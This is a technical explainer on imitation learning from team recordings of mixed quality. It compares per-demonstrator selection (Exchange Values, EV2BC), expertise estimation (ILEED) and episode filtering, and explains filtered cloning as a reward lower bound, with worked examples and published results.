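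Some datasets give people a new identifier in every episode, either for privacy or because nobody tracked them across episodes. A driver who crosses the same junction on Monday and Tuesday then counts as two demonstrators. If a recording shows forty drivers, they all get the same Exchange Value, so the trainer can rank recordings but not the drivers within them.

Clustering by variance doesn't help. The clusters with the greatest variance would separate demonstrators in high-scoring episodes from those in low-scoring ones, since that division is consistent with every score. Copying the top cluster would then amount to outcome-filtered cloning.

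Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this problem by first clustering the individual records by how people behaved, without looking at the scores, and then computing an Exchange Value for each cluster. If A, B, C and D had new identifiers in each of their six episodes, the trainer would see twelve people who had each played once. But if each of the four always plays in a recognisable way, each person's three records will fall into one cluster. The trainer then has four clusters instead of twelve identifiers and can recover the original Exchange Values.

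These values depend on how well the clustering groups people. If A and D move around the kitchen in much the same way and differ only in something the clustering ignores, their records will be grouped together and share a value of 0.33, the same as B's. To check for such errors, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the variance of Exchange Values within clusters. It was 5.11 for random clusters and 0.156 for the best possible ones. With half of the data, clustering by behaviour cut the variance by about 89%. Counted from the random level, that leaves about 0.56, so the typical gap between a person's own value and their cluster's falls from about 2.3 points to 0.75. The best possible clusters would reduce it to 0.4.

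A demonstrator's behaviour also depends on who else is present. A careful driver surrounded by reckless ones brakes hard and often, and may look reckless too. *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for games between two opponents. Its method trains a network to predict each of a player's actions from what the player has seen and done so far, together with a short list of numbers that stays fixed throughout the record. The observations already reflect the opponent's moves, so the fixed numbers mostly capture the player's own style. In a two-player version of the video game Pong, records of the same player had similar numbers, even though the network never received the players' identities. The method assumes that a player keeps to one strategy throughout an episode.

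### Judging expertise without any score

Some methods go further and estimate who is good from behaviour alone. The best known is ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It needs to know which person produced which record, but it uses no score. It assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same expert policy π* and that weaker people stray from it at random:

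πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ) / (number of possible actions)

Here ρᵢ is the expertise of person i. Someone with ρᵢ = 1 follows the expert policy exactly, and someone with ρᵢ = 0 picks actions at random. ILEED fits the expert policy and everyone's expertise together, choosing the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. People whose actions look scattered get a low expertise and so have less influence on the policy. If everyone's expertise is 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

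In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, one demonstrator chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Cloning both gives the average probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. ILEED uses evidence from other situations to estimate the second demonstrator's expertise here at only about 0.14, and it recovers the first demonstrator's probabilities.

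A single Exchange Value per person can't capture expertise that differs between situations. Beliaev and colleagues simulated three demonstrators who faced three tasks in a row. Each was expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 out of 1, and a policy cloned from all three scored 0.10. ILEED scored 0.70 by learning different tasks from different demonstrators.

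The evidence from real people is weaker. Beliaev and colleagues sorted chess players into five groups by rating and applied ILEED to endgames with only kings and pawns. The estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.9207 in the lowest group to 0.9328 and 0.9329 in the top two. But the groups were very large, so this result is little evidence of whether ILEED could rank individual players.

They also used recordings of six people operating a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Two operators were good, two were middling and two were poor. The table gives success rates in percent for ILEED and a standard form of cloning with memory.

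| Operators in the data | Cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Middling | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Good | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Poor and middling | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Poor and good | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Middling and good | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |

ILEED's gain was 7 or 8 points when the operators were about equally skilled, 3 or 4 when two groups were mixed, and zero with all six operators. If ILEED helped mainly by discounting weak operators, it should have helped most when strong and weak ones were mixed. But each figure is an average of only three runs, so the pattern could be partly chance. Even plain cloning did better when trained on data from both good and poor operators than on data from the good ones alone, probably because it had twice as many demonstrations.

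ILEED's assumption that bad conduct is random causes more trouble in teams. The saboteurs in the Overcooked experiment worked against their partners on purpose, and a driver who cuts in at the same spot every morning is predictable. If enough drivers share the habit, ILEED will rate it as expertise. Lei and colleagues point to the opposite error in rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is the best strategy but would be rated the worst under ILEED's assumption.

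Lei and colleagues compared ILEED with two ways of filtering records before cloning them. The first filter keeps the most predictable players. It shares ILEED's assumption but doesn't require scores or identities. The second uses the scores of 5% of the records to estimate how badly each style of play loses when it loses, and keeps the styles with the smallest losses. The table gives each policy's worst average result against any of the demonstrators, so higher is better.

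| Game | Cloning everyone | ILEED | Cloning the most predictable | Cloning those with the smallest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.83 | −0.71 | −0.61 | −0.34 |
| Limit Texas Hold'em (poker) | −1.26 | −0.41 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Connect Four | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The filter that used a few scores did best in all three games. The comparison somewhat overstates how well both filters perform, because Lei and colleagues tried several cut-offs for each game and reported the best. Each player in these games also has a separate result, so there was no shared score to divide.

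Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that bad behaviour is random. They treat each demonstrator as a mixture of the same two kinds of behaviour, one good and one bad, in different proportions. They train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and use the differences between demonstrators to separate the two kinds. But the model fits the data equally well if the labels "good" and "bad" are swapped, so that a person who is 90% good becomes 90% bad. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge at least one recorded action. Team scores might instead show which kind is good, if episodes with more of one kind tended to score higher.

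## Does copying only the highest-ranked demonstrators make a good team?

To turn a ranking into a training method, the trainer has to choose a cut-off. Franzmeyer and colleagues clone only the people whose Exchange Value is above a threshold c, and call this EV2BC (Exchange Value based Behavior Cloning). Its loss is

L(π) = − Σₙ Σ log π(aₙ | s) × 1(EVₙ > c)

The first sum runs over the demonstrators, and the second over the situations s and actions aₙ in demonstrator n's records. The last factor is 1 if the demonstrator's Exchange Value exceeds c and 0 otherwise, so this is the ordinary cloning loss without the demonstrators who score c or lower.

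EV2BC keeps everything a chosen person did, in bad episodes as well as good ones. Among A, B, C and D, a threshold of zero selects A and B, whose Exchange Values are 4.33 and 0.33. EV2BC then keeps all six of their records, including B's from the BD episode, which scored 3. It drops D's record from the AD episode, although that episode scored 6.

| Threshold | People copied | Individual records kept | Expected score of two copies |
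|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | A, B, C, D | 12 | 5.5 |
| −2 | A, B, C | 9 | 7.3 |
| 0 | A, B | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 12 |

The last column assumes that a team's score is the sum of its members' contributions, that a copy contributes as much as the person it copies, and that each copy imitates one of the chosen people, picked at random for each episode. Under these assumptions, two copies of A would beat every recorded team, the best of which scored 9.

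Raising the threshold selects better people but leaves less data to learn from. A's three records may not include some situations that the policy will encounter later. A high threshold also favours people who scored well by luck, especially when each has few episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the threshold according to how much data they had, copying people above the 90th, 67th or 50th percentile in different games. A percentile threshold keeps the same share of people even if the whole pool is reckless. With a threshold of zero, chance differences in their scores determine who gets copied when everyone is equally good.

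A trainer can also give the weaker data less weight instead of discarding it. Bui and Mai tested their method against a form of cloning that weights whole recordings this way. Its loss gives weight β to a small set of expert recordings and 1 − β to a larger set that contains both the expert recordings and others of unknown quality. With β = 1, the policy learns only from the experts. Weighting demonstrators in the same way would let the low-ranked ones supply examples of situations that the best ones never met, but the policy might also learn some of their bad habits.

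### Tests in three games

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared EV2BC with plain cloning and with Group-BC, a form of outcome-filtered cloning that imitates everyone in episodes whose team score is above a chosen percentile. For each method, they trained a single policy, filled every position on the team with a copy of it, and measured the team score. The numbers after ± in the tables below are standard deviations, mostly over five training runs.

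In the first game, Tragedy of the Commons, several players draw on a shared resource. The demonstrators were simple programs, either 12 playing in groups of three or 120 playing in groups of ten. For each of three team scores, the researchers copied the top tenth of demonstrators.

| Team score | Demonstrators | Plain cloning | Group-BC | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource left at the end | 12 | 2,693.6 ± 139.1 | 5,324.2 ± 210.8 | 10,576.8 ± 307.4 |
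| Total consumed | 12 | 50.6 ± 2.4 | 100.0 ± 20.1 | 342.8 ± 49.4 |
| Resource left at the end | 120 | 2,028.8 ± 60.9 | 3,400.5 ± 100.9 | 8,123.4 ± 600.8 |
| Total consumed | 120 | 38.9 ± 10.4 | 77.1 ± 14.1 | 270.0 ± 50.0 |
| Least consumed by any member | 120 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 3.5 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 7.1 |

With 12 demonstrators, the lowest consumption by any member was 4.6 ± 1.0 for Group-BC and 44.2 ± 6.4 for EV2BC. These gains are by far the largest in the study, and group size may help explain them. If ten people are drawn at random from 120, the chance that all ten are in the top tenth is less than one in a trillion. Even the best recorded groups therefore contain people who lower the score, and Group-BC copies those people too. EV2BC can form a whole team from copies of the best people, even though no such team was recorded.

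The second game was Overcooked, played in two kitchen layouts, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. Each layout had three datasets. The "mixed" dataset had 100 simulated demonstrators, ranging evenly from helpful to obstructive. The "adversarial" dataset had 75 simulated demonstrators that were close to optimal and 25 that were saboteurs. The third dataset came from human players, who had a new identifier in every episode, so the researchers first clustered the records by behaviour. EV2BC copied the top half of the demonstrators.

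This comparison included OMAR, an offline reinforcement learning method, which means that it uses fixed recordings to learn which actions lead to more reward.

| Layout and data | Plain cloning | Group-BC | OMAR | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, mixed | 10.8 ± 2.1 | 54.2 ± 5.5 | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 91.6 ± 12.1 |
| Cramped Room, adversarial | 40.8 ± 12.7 | 64.8 ± 7.6 | 25.6 ± 8.9 | 104.2 ± 10.3 |
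| Cramped Room, human | 153.3 ± 11.5 | 163.3 ± 6.1 | 12.5 ± 4.5 | 170.9 ± 6.8 |
| Coordination Ring, mixed | 15.4 ± 4.5 | 24.0 ± 4.7 | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 30.2 ± 6.9 |
| Coordination Ring, adversarial | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 14.6 ± 2.5 | 9.5 ± 3.5 | 12.4 ± 2.7 |
| Coordination Ring, human | 104.9 ± 12.4 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 12.4 ± 6.0 | 114.9 ± 5.1 |

The gains over plain cloning were only about 10% on the human data, which matter most for anyone who wants to copy real people. Most of the players were presumably trying to cooperate, which leaves less bad conduct to remove. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the published figures only partly support that. By a rough t-test, EV2BC's lead over plain cloning in Cramped Room is fairly convincing (p is about 0.02), but its lead over Group-BC could be chance (about 0.10). In Coordination Ring, its lead over Group-BC is convincing (about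 0.01), but its lead over plain cloning isn't (about 0.15). All the runs used the same recordings, so the spread across runs doesn't show how much the results would change with different players.

Group-BC scored higher only once, on the adversarial data in Coordination Ring, with 14.6 against 12.4. The difference is smaller than either spread. Every method did badly there, which is more striking. Three quarters of the demonstrators were nearly optimal, yet the team that copied the top half scored about a ninth as much as the clones of human players in the same kitchen. The datasets differ in other ways, but removing saboteurs was clearly not enough to make a good team.

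OMAR scored 12.5 on human data, compared with 153.3 for plain cloning, but its results are weak evidence about offline reinforcement learning in general. Its only reward was the team score, given at the last of 400 steps, so it had to infer which of hundreds of earlier actions had mattered. A method that receives useful rewards along the way might do much better.

The third game was StarCraft, a battle game, played on three maps with teams of three to six units. The researchers made 200 demonstrators of varying skill by saving policies at different stages of training, then recorded 100 random teams. EV2BC copied the top third of the demonstrators.

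| Map | Plain cloning | Group-BC | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 12.1 ± 1.8 | 15.4 ± 2.4 | 17.4 ± 1.6 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 13.1 ± 2.0 | 16.6 ± 1.9 | 20.3 ± 2.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 9.1 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 0.9 |

EV2BC led on all three maps, though its lead over Group-BC on the first and last could be due to chance. OMAR did worse than plain cloning, and the published results omit it. Each demonstrator appeared in only 1.5 to 3 episodes on average, so the individual rankings must have been very noisy without clustering.

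Across the three games, EV2BC beat Group-BC in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is good evidence that selecting people can work better than selecting episodes, but 13 of the 15 comparisons used simulated demonstrators. EV2BC assumes that each demonstrator behaves similarly from one episode to the next, and a fixed program fits that assumption much better than a person who gets tired, learns or loses their temper.

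### One policy in every seat

A team of good individuals can still lack a role it needs. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out when specialists beat the best team whose members all behave identically. In their model, each member divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule turns the efforts on each task into a task score, and another combines these scores into a team score.

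Suppose two robots have two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts on it, and the team's score is the lower of the two task scores. Two specialists, one on each task, score 1. If the robots must behave identically, their best score is 0.5, which they get by splitting their effort equally between the tasks. With four robots and four tasks, specialists still score 1, while identical robots score at most 0.25. But if each task's score is the average effort of all the robots, identical robots can do as well as specialists.

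More generally, specialists have an advantage when a task rewards concentrated effort and the team score rewards covering every task. Amir and colleagues trained teams in simulated navigation, tag and football, and found that the theory predicted well which scoring rules favoured specialists. In the football drill, one player had to score while the other blocked an opponent.

A single policy can still play several roles if its observations show which role is free. Amir and colleagues found that separate networks lost their advantage once teammates sharing a network could observe each other well enough. For example, one copy of a football policy can go forward when it observes the other staying back. EV2BC's single policy is therefore less limiting than it first seems, provided the training data contain examples of every role.

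A threshold can remove those examples. In the earlier football example, A and B were strikers, C and D were goalkeepers, and the scores were AC = 8, AD = 6, BC = 5 and BD = 3. The difference of means gives A an Exchange Value of 3, C 2, D −2 and B −3. A threshold of zero keeps A and C, the better striker and the better goalkeeper, but a threshold of 2.5 keeps only A. The policy would then never learn to keep goal. If the recordings show who played which role, the trainer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each role.

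### Partners who suit each other

Even when everyone has the same role, the best individuals may not make the best team. Suppose B and C work so well together that they score 11 instead of 5, while the other pairs score as before. This changes the Exchange Values.

| Person | Mean score with the person | Mean score without | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.67 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| B | 7.67 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
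| C | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 3.67 | 9.33 | −5.67 |

A and B tie for first place, so a threshold of 2 selects them. But team AB scores 9, while team BC scores 11. C ranks below A and B because C's excellent results with B count for only a third of C's average.

Cloning both B and C doesn't solve the problem if one policy fills both seats. Suppose each copy of the policy imitates B in half the episodes and C in the other half, independently of its partner. In half the episodes, one copy imitates B and the other imitates C, and the team scores 11. In a quarter, both imitate B, which should score 6, and in the remaining quarter both imitate C, which should score 4. The average is 8, lower than the 9 expected from copying A and B. To get 11 points, the trainer needs a separate policy for each person, or one policy with an input that specifies whom to imitate.

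Two copies of A might score 12 points, more than either pair, but only if A adds as much beside another A as beside anyone else. No recording can confirm this, since nobody plays in a team with themselves. If A's value comes from a job that only one person needs to do, such as calling out orders, the second A may add nothing.

Conflicting conventions cause a similar problem. Suppose the cooks in one excellent group always pass each other on the left, and those in another always pass on the right. Everyone would have a high Exchange Value if they mostly worked within their own group. But a policy cloned from both groups would choose left half the time, and two copies choosing independently would collide in half their encounters.

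A trainer can look for combinations like BC by comparing the scores of whole teams, but this quickly becomes impractical. A pool of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs and about 75 million teams of five. Almost none of those teams will appear in the recordings, and a high score from a single episode may be luck.

### When others change their behaviour

So far, every teammate has behaved as expected. A policy can reproduce the recorded score perfectly under those conditions and still fail when someone departs from the usual pattern. Tang, Swamy and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers and learns from the recommendations of an earlier version. They distinguish two ways of comparing the copy with the original:

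- The value gap is the largest amount by which any driver is worse off under the copy, if everyone follows the recommendations.
- The regret gap compares how much a driver could gain by ignoring the recommendations. It is the largest such gain under the copy minus the largest under the original.

If no driver could save time by disobeying the old app, but one driver could save ten minutes by disobeying the copy, the regret gap is ten minutes. The value gap may still be zero, because it measures only what happens when every driver obeys. Ordinary cloning can bring the value gap to zero as its predictions improve, which is enough if everyone obeys.

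Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can match an expert's recorded behaviour exactly and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the episode. In their proof, the expert's recommendations never lead to a certain situation, so the recordings don't show how the expert would respond to it. One participant can create that situation by disobeying. The expert's response would make disobeying pointless, but the copy has no example to follow and may respond badly.

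More recordings of the same kind don't always help. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studied two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The demonstrators played a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing only their own behaviour. The study measured how exploitable the copies were, meaning how much an opponent could gain by changing strategy against them. In some games, every method that learns only from recordings leaves the copies exploitable, even with unlimited data. In the experiments, cloning failed in such a game, while a method that could ask the expert what to do in new situations succeeded. When the recordings covered the situations an exploiting opponent would choose, cloning could need less data than the method that asked the expert.

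The recordings must even cover moves that would be foolish against an expert. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game of three situations. The second player chooses whether to stay in a safe area, where nobody scores, or enter a contest that an expert first player would win by 1 point on average. Against an expert, the second player stays away, so the contest never appears in the recordings. A copy of the first player therefore never learns how to play the contest, and if it plays predictably there, the second player can enter and win.

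Some settings are much safer. As Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove, an exact copy of demonstrators who play a Nash equilibrium is itself an equilibrium if the demonstrators visited every possible situation. They also give a guarantee for imperfect copies when each demonstrator's strategy is dominant, or best whatever the others do. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the most that any player can gain by deviating is at most

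2nε / (1 − γ)²

Here n is the number of players, ε measures how far the copied action probabilities are from the demonstrators', and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With two players and γ = 0.9, the limit is 400ε. No player could gain more than 20 in such a game anyway, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is below 0.05. Road users rarely have dominant strategies, because the best speed or gap depends on what other drivers do.

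These theorems assume expert demonstrators, and the strongest results concern opponents rather than teammates, but the same gap in the data can arise at the junction. Suppose EV2BC selects careful drivers who rarely met anyone cutting in. Once other drivers learn that the copies always give way, they may cut in far more often than anyone did in the recordings, and the copies would have few examples of those situations.

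EV2BC has an advantage over Group-BC because it keeps good demonstrators' records from low-scoring episodes. If D obstructed B, B's record from the BD episode may show how to cope with an obstructive partner, and a filter that keeps only high-scoring episodes would discard it. It is unknown whether keeping such records makes the trained policy more robust. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested EV2BC only in teams of its own copies, and most experiments on multi-agent imitation rely on strong assumptions or cooperative settings, according to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026). Developers could first test robustness by pairing the trained policy with simulated copies of the demonstrators they rejected, since those partners are the most likely to cause trouble.

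## What is learned by copying everyone in the successful episodes?

Outcome-filtered cloning selects episodes instead of people, so the trainer needs no identifiers and no estimate of anyone's contribution. It has four steps:

1. Give every recorded episode a team score Y.
2. Choose a threshold c, which can be a fixed score or a percentile such as the top tenth.
3. Keep the episodes that score above c, with the individual records of everyone in them.
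4. Train a policy on those records by behaviour cloning.

The loss is

L(π) = − Σₑ 1(Yₑ > c) Σ log π(a | s)

The first sum runs over the episodes e, and the second over every action that any participant took in that episode. The factor of 0 or 1 is assigned to each episode, whereas EV2BC assigns it to each person. Group-BC is a method of this kind, and it usually performed better than plain cloning and usually worse than EV2BC.

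Developers of language models use the same procedure to improve a model on its own work. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model further on the solutions whose answers are correct, often for several rounds. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists STaR, ReST and part of the training of Meta's Llama 2 among the successful examples. Each solution has a single author, so there is no credit to divide, but the model still learns any bad steps in a solution that reaches the correct answer.

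### What the filter keeps from a team

For A, B, C and D, the top half of the six episodes is AB, AC and AD. The filter keeps three records from A and one each from B, C and D. D adds nothing to any team, yet supplies as much data as B or C. Under the same assumptions as before, a stricter threshold removes D:

| Episodes kept | Share of data from A | Share from D | Expected score of two copies |
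|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.5 |
| AB, AC, AD | 1/2 | 1/6 | 7.7 |
| AB, AC | 1/2 | 0 | 8.5 |
| AB | 1/2 | 0 | 9 |

The expected score is the average score of the episodes kept, so it can't exceed the best recorded score of 9. Copying A alone would give 12, but no threshold raises A's share above half, because A always has a partner.

Keeping only the successful episodes also selects less strongly for individual skill as teams grow. Suppose that teams form at random, members' contributions follow a bell curve and add up, and luck plays no part. The average member of the top tenth of pairs is 1.24 standard deviations better than the average person. The figure falls to 0.55 for teams of ten and 0.28 for forty drivers at a junction. If a trainer could rank individuals and copy the top tenth, the people copied would average 1.75, whatever the team size.

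### Why it is a form of reinforcement learning

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use a known inequality to connect cloning to this goal, although the two seem different.

Let p₀(τ) be the probability that the demonstrators produce an episode τ, let p(τ) be the probability that the policy does, and let R(τ) be the reward, which must not be negative. If the demonstrators sometimes produce every episode that the policy can, the policy's expected reward J is an average over the demonstrators' episodes, reweighted by the ratio x = p(τ)/p₀(τ):

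J = E₀[ x R(τ) ]

For any positive x, x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality only when x = 1. Multiplying both sides by R keeps the direction of the inequality because R isn't negative, so

J ≥ E₀[ R(τ) (1 + log p(τ) − log p₀(τ)) ] = E₀[ R(τ) log p(τ) ] + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the policy. The term log p(τ) is the sum of log π(a | s) over the episode's actions, plus terms for chance events that the policy doesn't control. Behaviour cloning that weights each episode by its reward therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward. If R is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, this is outcome-filtered cloning, and the expected reward is the probability of beating the threshold. The argument also covers teams if every member runs a copy of the policy.

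A policy that maximises the lower bound may still be far from the best one. In an example from Qin and Springenberg, the left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and the right lever always does. The demonstrators pull each lever equally often, so 100 episodes include about 25 successes with the left lever and 50 with the right. A policy cloned from the successful episodes therefore pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. The table shows why the average is no higher.

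| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −∞ |

The bound equals the true reward at the demonstrators' own policy and gets looser further from it. As the policy approaches the best policy, the bound falls without limit, because the best policy gives zero probability to the 25 recorded successes on the left.

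### Tightening the bound with importance weights

The trainer can move the point at which the bound is exact. Let q be another probability distribution over episodes, usually that of a slightly older version of the policy being trained. Writing p/p₀ as (q/p₀) × (p/q) and applying the inequality to p/q gives

J ≥ E₀[ (q(τ)/p₀(τ)) R(τ) log p(τ) ] + constant

The ratio q/p₀ is an importance weight, and the new bound is exact when the policy matches q. After one round of cloning in the lever example, q is 2/3 for right and 1/3 for left, so the weights are 4/3 and 2/3. The weighted successes are 66.7 on the right and 16.7 on the left, or 4 to 1. The odds of pulling right double with every round, so the policy approaches the best one, which always pulls right.

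Failed episodes don't enter this sum, but they still matter through p₀, which measures how often the demonstrators tried each lever. An error in p₀ can reverse the result. Suppose the demonstrators pulled left 80 times, with 40 successes, and right 20 times, with 20 successes. With the correct p₀, the policy learns to pull right. If the trainer wrongly assumes that they tried both levers equally often, the policy learns to pull left, because left has more successes. Nobody knows p₀ exactly for human demonstrators, and Qin and Springenberg suggest estimating it by first cloning all the data.

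Importance weights can also become extreme. If the policy is 10% more likely than the demonstrators to take each of 100 recorded actions, that episode's weight is about 13,800. In a team, all members' ratios are multiplied, so Qin and Springenberg's remedy of capping or smoothing the weights would matter even more.

A language model trained with the method on 1,000 selected solutions to hard problems scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary training on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the difference is three questions. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%.

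Other ways of reweighting can do harm. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied a method that gives a demonstration more weight the more probable the model already finds it. Training then makes the heavily weighted demonstrations even more probable, so the model may rely on fewer of them over time. On medical questions, training on 10,000 examples this way lowered a model's score from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary cloning raised it to 33.4%. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the reweighted version's score to 42.0%. With 100,000 examples, reweighting beat ordinary cloning even without the penalty, 38.1% to 35.7%.

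### When luck decides which episodes pass

Suppose a demonstrator can make a safe choice that always scores 1, or a gamble that scores 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The gamble averages 0. The recordings contain 100 episodes of each, and about 25 of the gambles succeed.

| What the trainer copies | Share of safe choices | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 episodes | 50% | 0.5 |
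| The best 25 | 0% | 0 |
| All that score above 0 | 80% | 0.8 |
| All, weighted by score plus 1 | 67% | 0.67 |

The best 25 episodes are all gambles, so the strict filter produces a worse policy than copying everything. More data would not help, because the best eighth of a much larger collection would still contain only gambles. This is consistent with the derivation, because the strict filter rewards scores above 1 and only gambling can produce them.

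Weighting by the score itself takes averages into account, but the trainer must first add a constant to make every weight non-negative. Larger constants bring the method closer to plain cloning. For example, adding 2 instead of 1 lowers the share of safe choices from 67% to 60%.

### Good conduct in failed episodes

Keeping only AB, AC and AD discards two of B's three records, although B added 3 points in each of those episodes.

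Even when everyone is competent, keeping only the best episodes can discard too much data. Qin and Springenberg trained policies to imitate recordings of a robot doing tasks in a simulated kitchen. A policy trained on all the recordings scored 62.5, while one trained on the top 5% scored 28.9. Training first on other, less successful recordings and then on a small set of the best ones raised the score to 45.6, closing about half the gap.

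Discarded data also mattered in an early theoretical comparison of filtered cloning with offline reinforcement learning. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) derived limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. For filtered cloning, the limit grows in proportion to the length of the task. For offline reinforcement learning, it can grow with only the square root of the length if the recordings are noisy but cover the situations the best policy would meet. In that case, a task 100 times as long has a limit only 10 times as high.

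Offline reinforcement learning can combine the good parts of different failed episodes. If one robot gets lost in the second half of a maze and another in the first half, their good halves together show the whole route, but filtering for successful episodes discards both recordings. When every demonstrator is already an expert, there is no bad conduct to remove, so filtering only reduces the amount of data.

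These are worst-case limits for a single actor, so they don't show which method will do better on a given task. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, offline reinforcement learning needed careful tuning to beat cloning reliably.

### Learning what to avoid

Failed episodes also show what not to do, but giving them a negative weight, so that training lowers their probability, leaves the loss with no minimum. Halving the probability of a failed episode lowers the loss by the same amount whether the probability was 1% or 0.0001%, so training can keep lowering it until the model breaks.

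*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) reduces the influence of a failed attempt as it becomes less likely. It multiplies the failure's weight by p/p₀, capped at 1, where p is the attempt's current probability and p₀ is its original probability. A failure that has become a tenth as likely therefore has a tenth of the influence. Successes keep their full weight. When a language model was trained on school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell substantially over training if negative weights were used without this correction, but kept improving with it. Over several rounds, and with some selection of the data, models with 8 billion parameters matched one with 70 billion.

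Each of those attempts was made by one individual. In a team, a failure counts against everyone present, including those who played well. If the trainer gives A, B, C and D a point for each record in the top three episodes and subtracts one for each record in the bottom three, A gets 3 and the others get −1 each. Using the failures makes A stand out more, but it still scores B the same as D and discourages B's conduct.

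### Graded weights and hard cut-offs

A hard cut-off treats an episode just above the threshold the same as the best one, and ignores an episode just below it. Qin and Springenberg compared this with graded weights on simulated walking and running tasks. They kept the top tenth of episodes and sorted them into three overlapping groups, so the best episodes counted more than once. The table gives results for recordings of mixed quality, and higher scores are better. IQL is an offline reinforcement learning method.

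| Task | Cloning everything | Top tenth | Top tenth, graded | Graded, with importance weights | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 35.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| Hopper | 18.1 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d | 26.0 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 73.9 |

Grading added 4 to 7 points. On recordings from stronger policies, the three filtered versions were within 2 points of each other on every task, so grading seems to help only when quality varies a lot among the episodes kept.

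Keeping some weight on the rejected episodes can help too. When Bui and Mai split the weight equally between the expert episodes and the whole dataset, cloning scored higher on 16 of 19 StarCraft tasks than it did with the expert episodes alone. The labels were imperfect, so some of the rejected episodes may have been good.

A strict filter can do better than soft weights. Keeping the top half of the six episodes of A, B, C and D gives two copies an expected score of 7.7, compared with 6.6 for weighting all six by their scores. Strict filtering has little downside here because the scores contain no luck and the example ignores the harm from having less data.

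### Labelling episodes that have no scores

The labels in that comparison came from MisoDICE, Bui and Mai's method for team recordings without scores. It first ranks the episodes:

1. A language model reads descriptions of two team episodes, including each unit's health, position and actions, and picks the better one. It does this for many random pairs.
2. A second program learns a reward for each moment of play that fits those choices. This step is meant to smooth out the language model's mistakes.
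3. The trainer adds up the rewards in each episode and labels the k highest-ranked episodes as expert.

MisoDICE then trains on all the episodes, giving more weight to moments that resemble expert play or lead to it. This is more fine-grained than filtering whole episodes, but every team member gets the same weight at any given moment. If one unit wastes its shot while the others fight well, the policy learns equally from all of them.

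Bui and Mai mixed 200 expert episodes with 1,000 poor ones and removed the labels. MisoDICE had or tied for the best average score on all 19 tasks. It generally did best with k near 200, the true number of expert episodes, which someone training on real recordings wouldn't know. The language model gave poor judgments on simulated robots, whose recordings are harder to interpret than those of a battle. Bui and Mai used a rule-based judge for the robot tasks, which requires someone to already know what good performance looks like.

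### When the simple filter is enough

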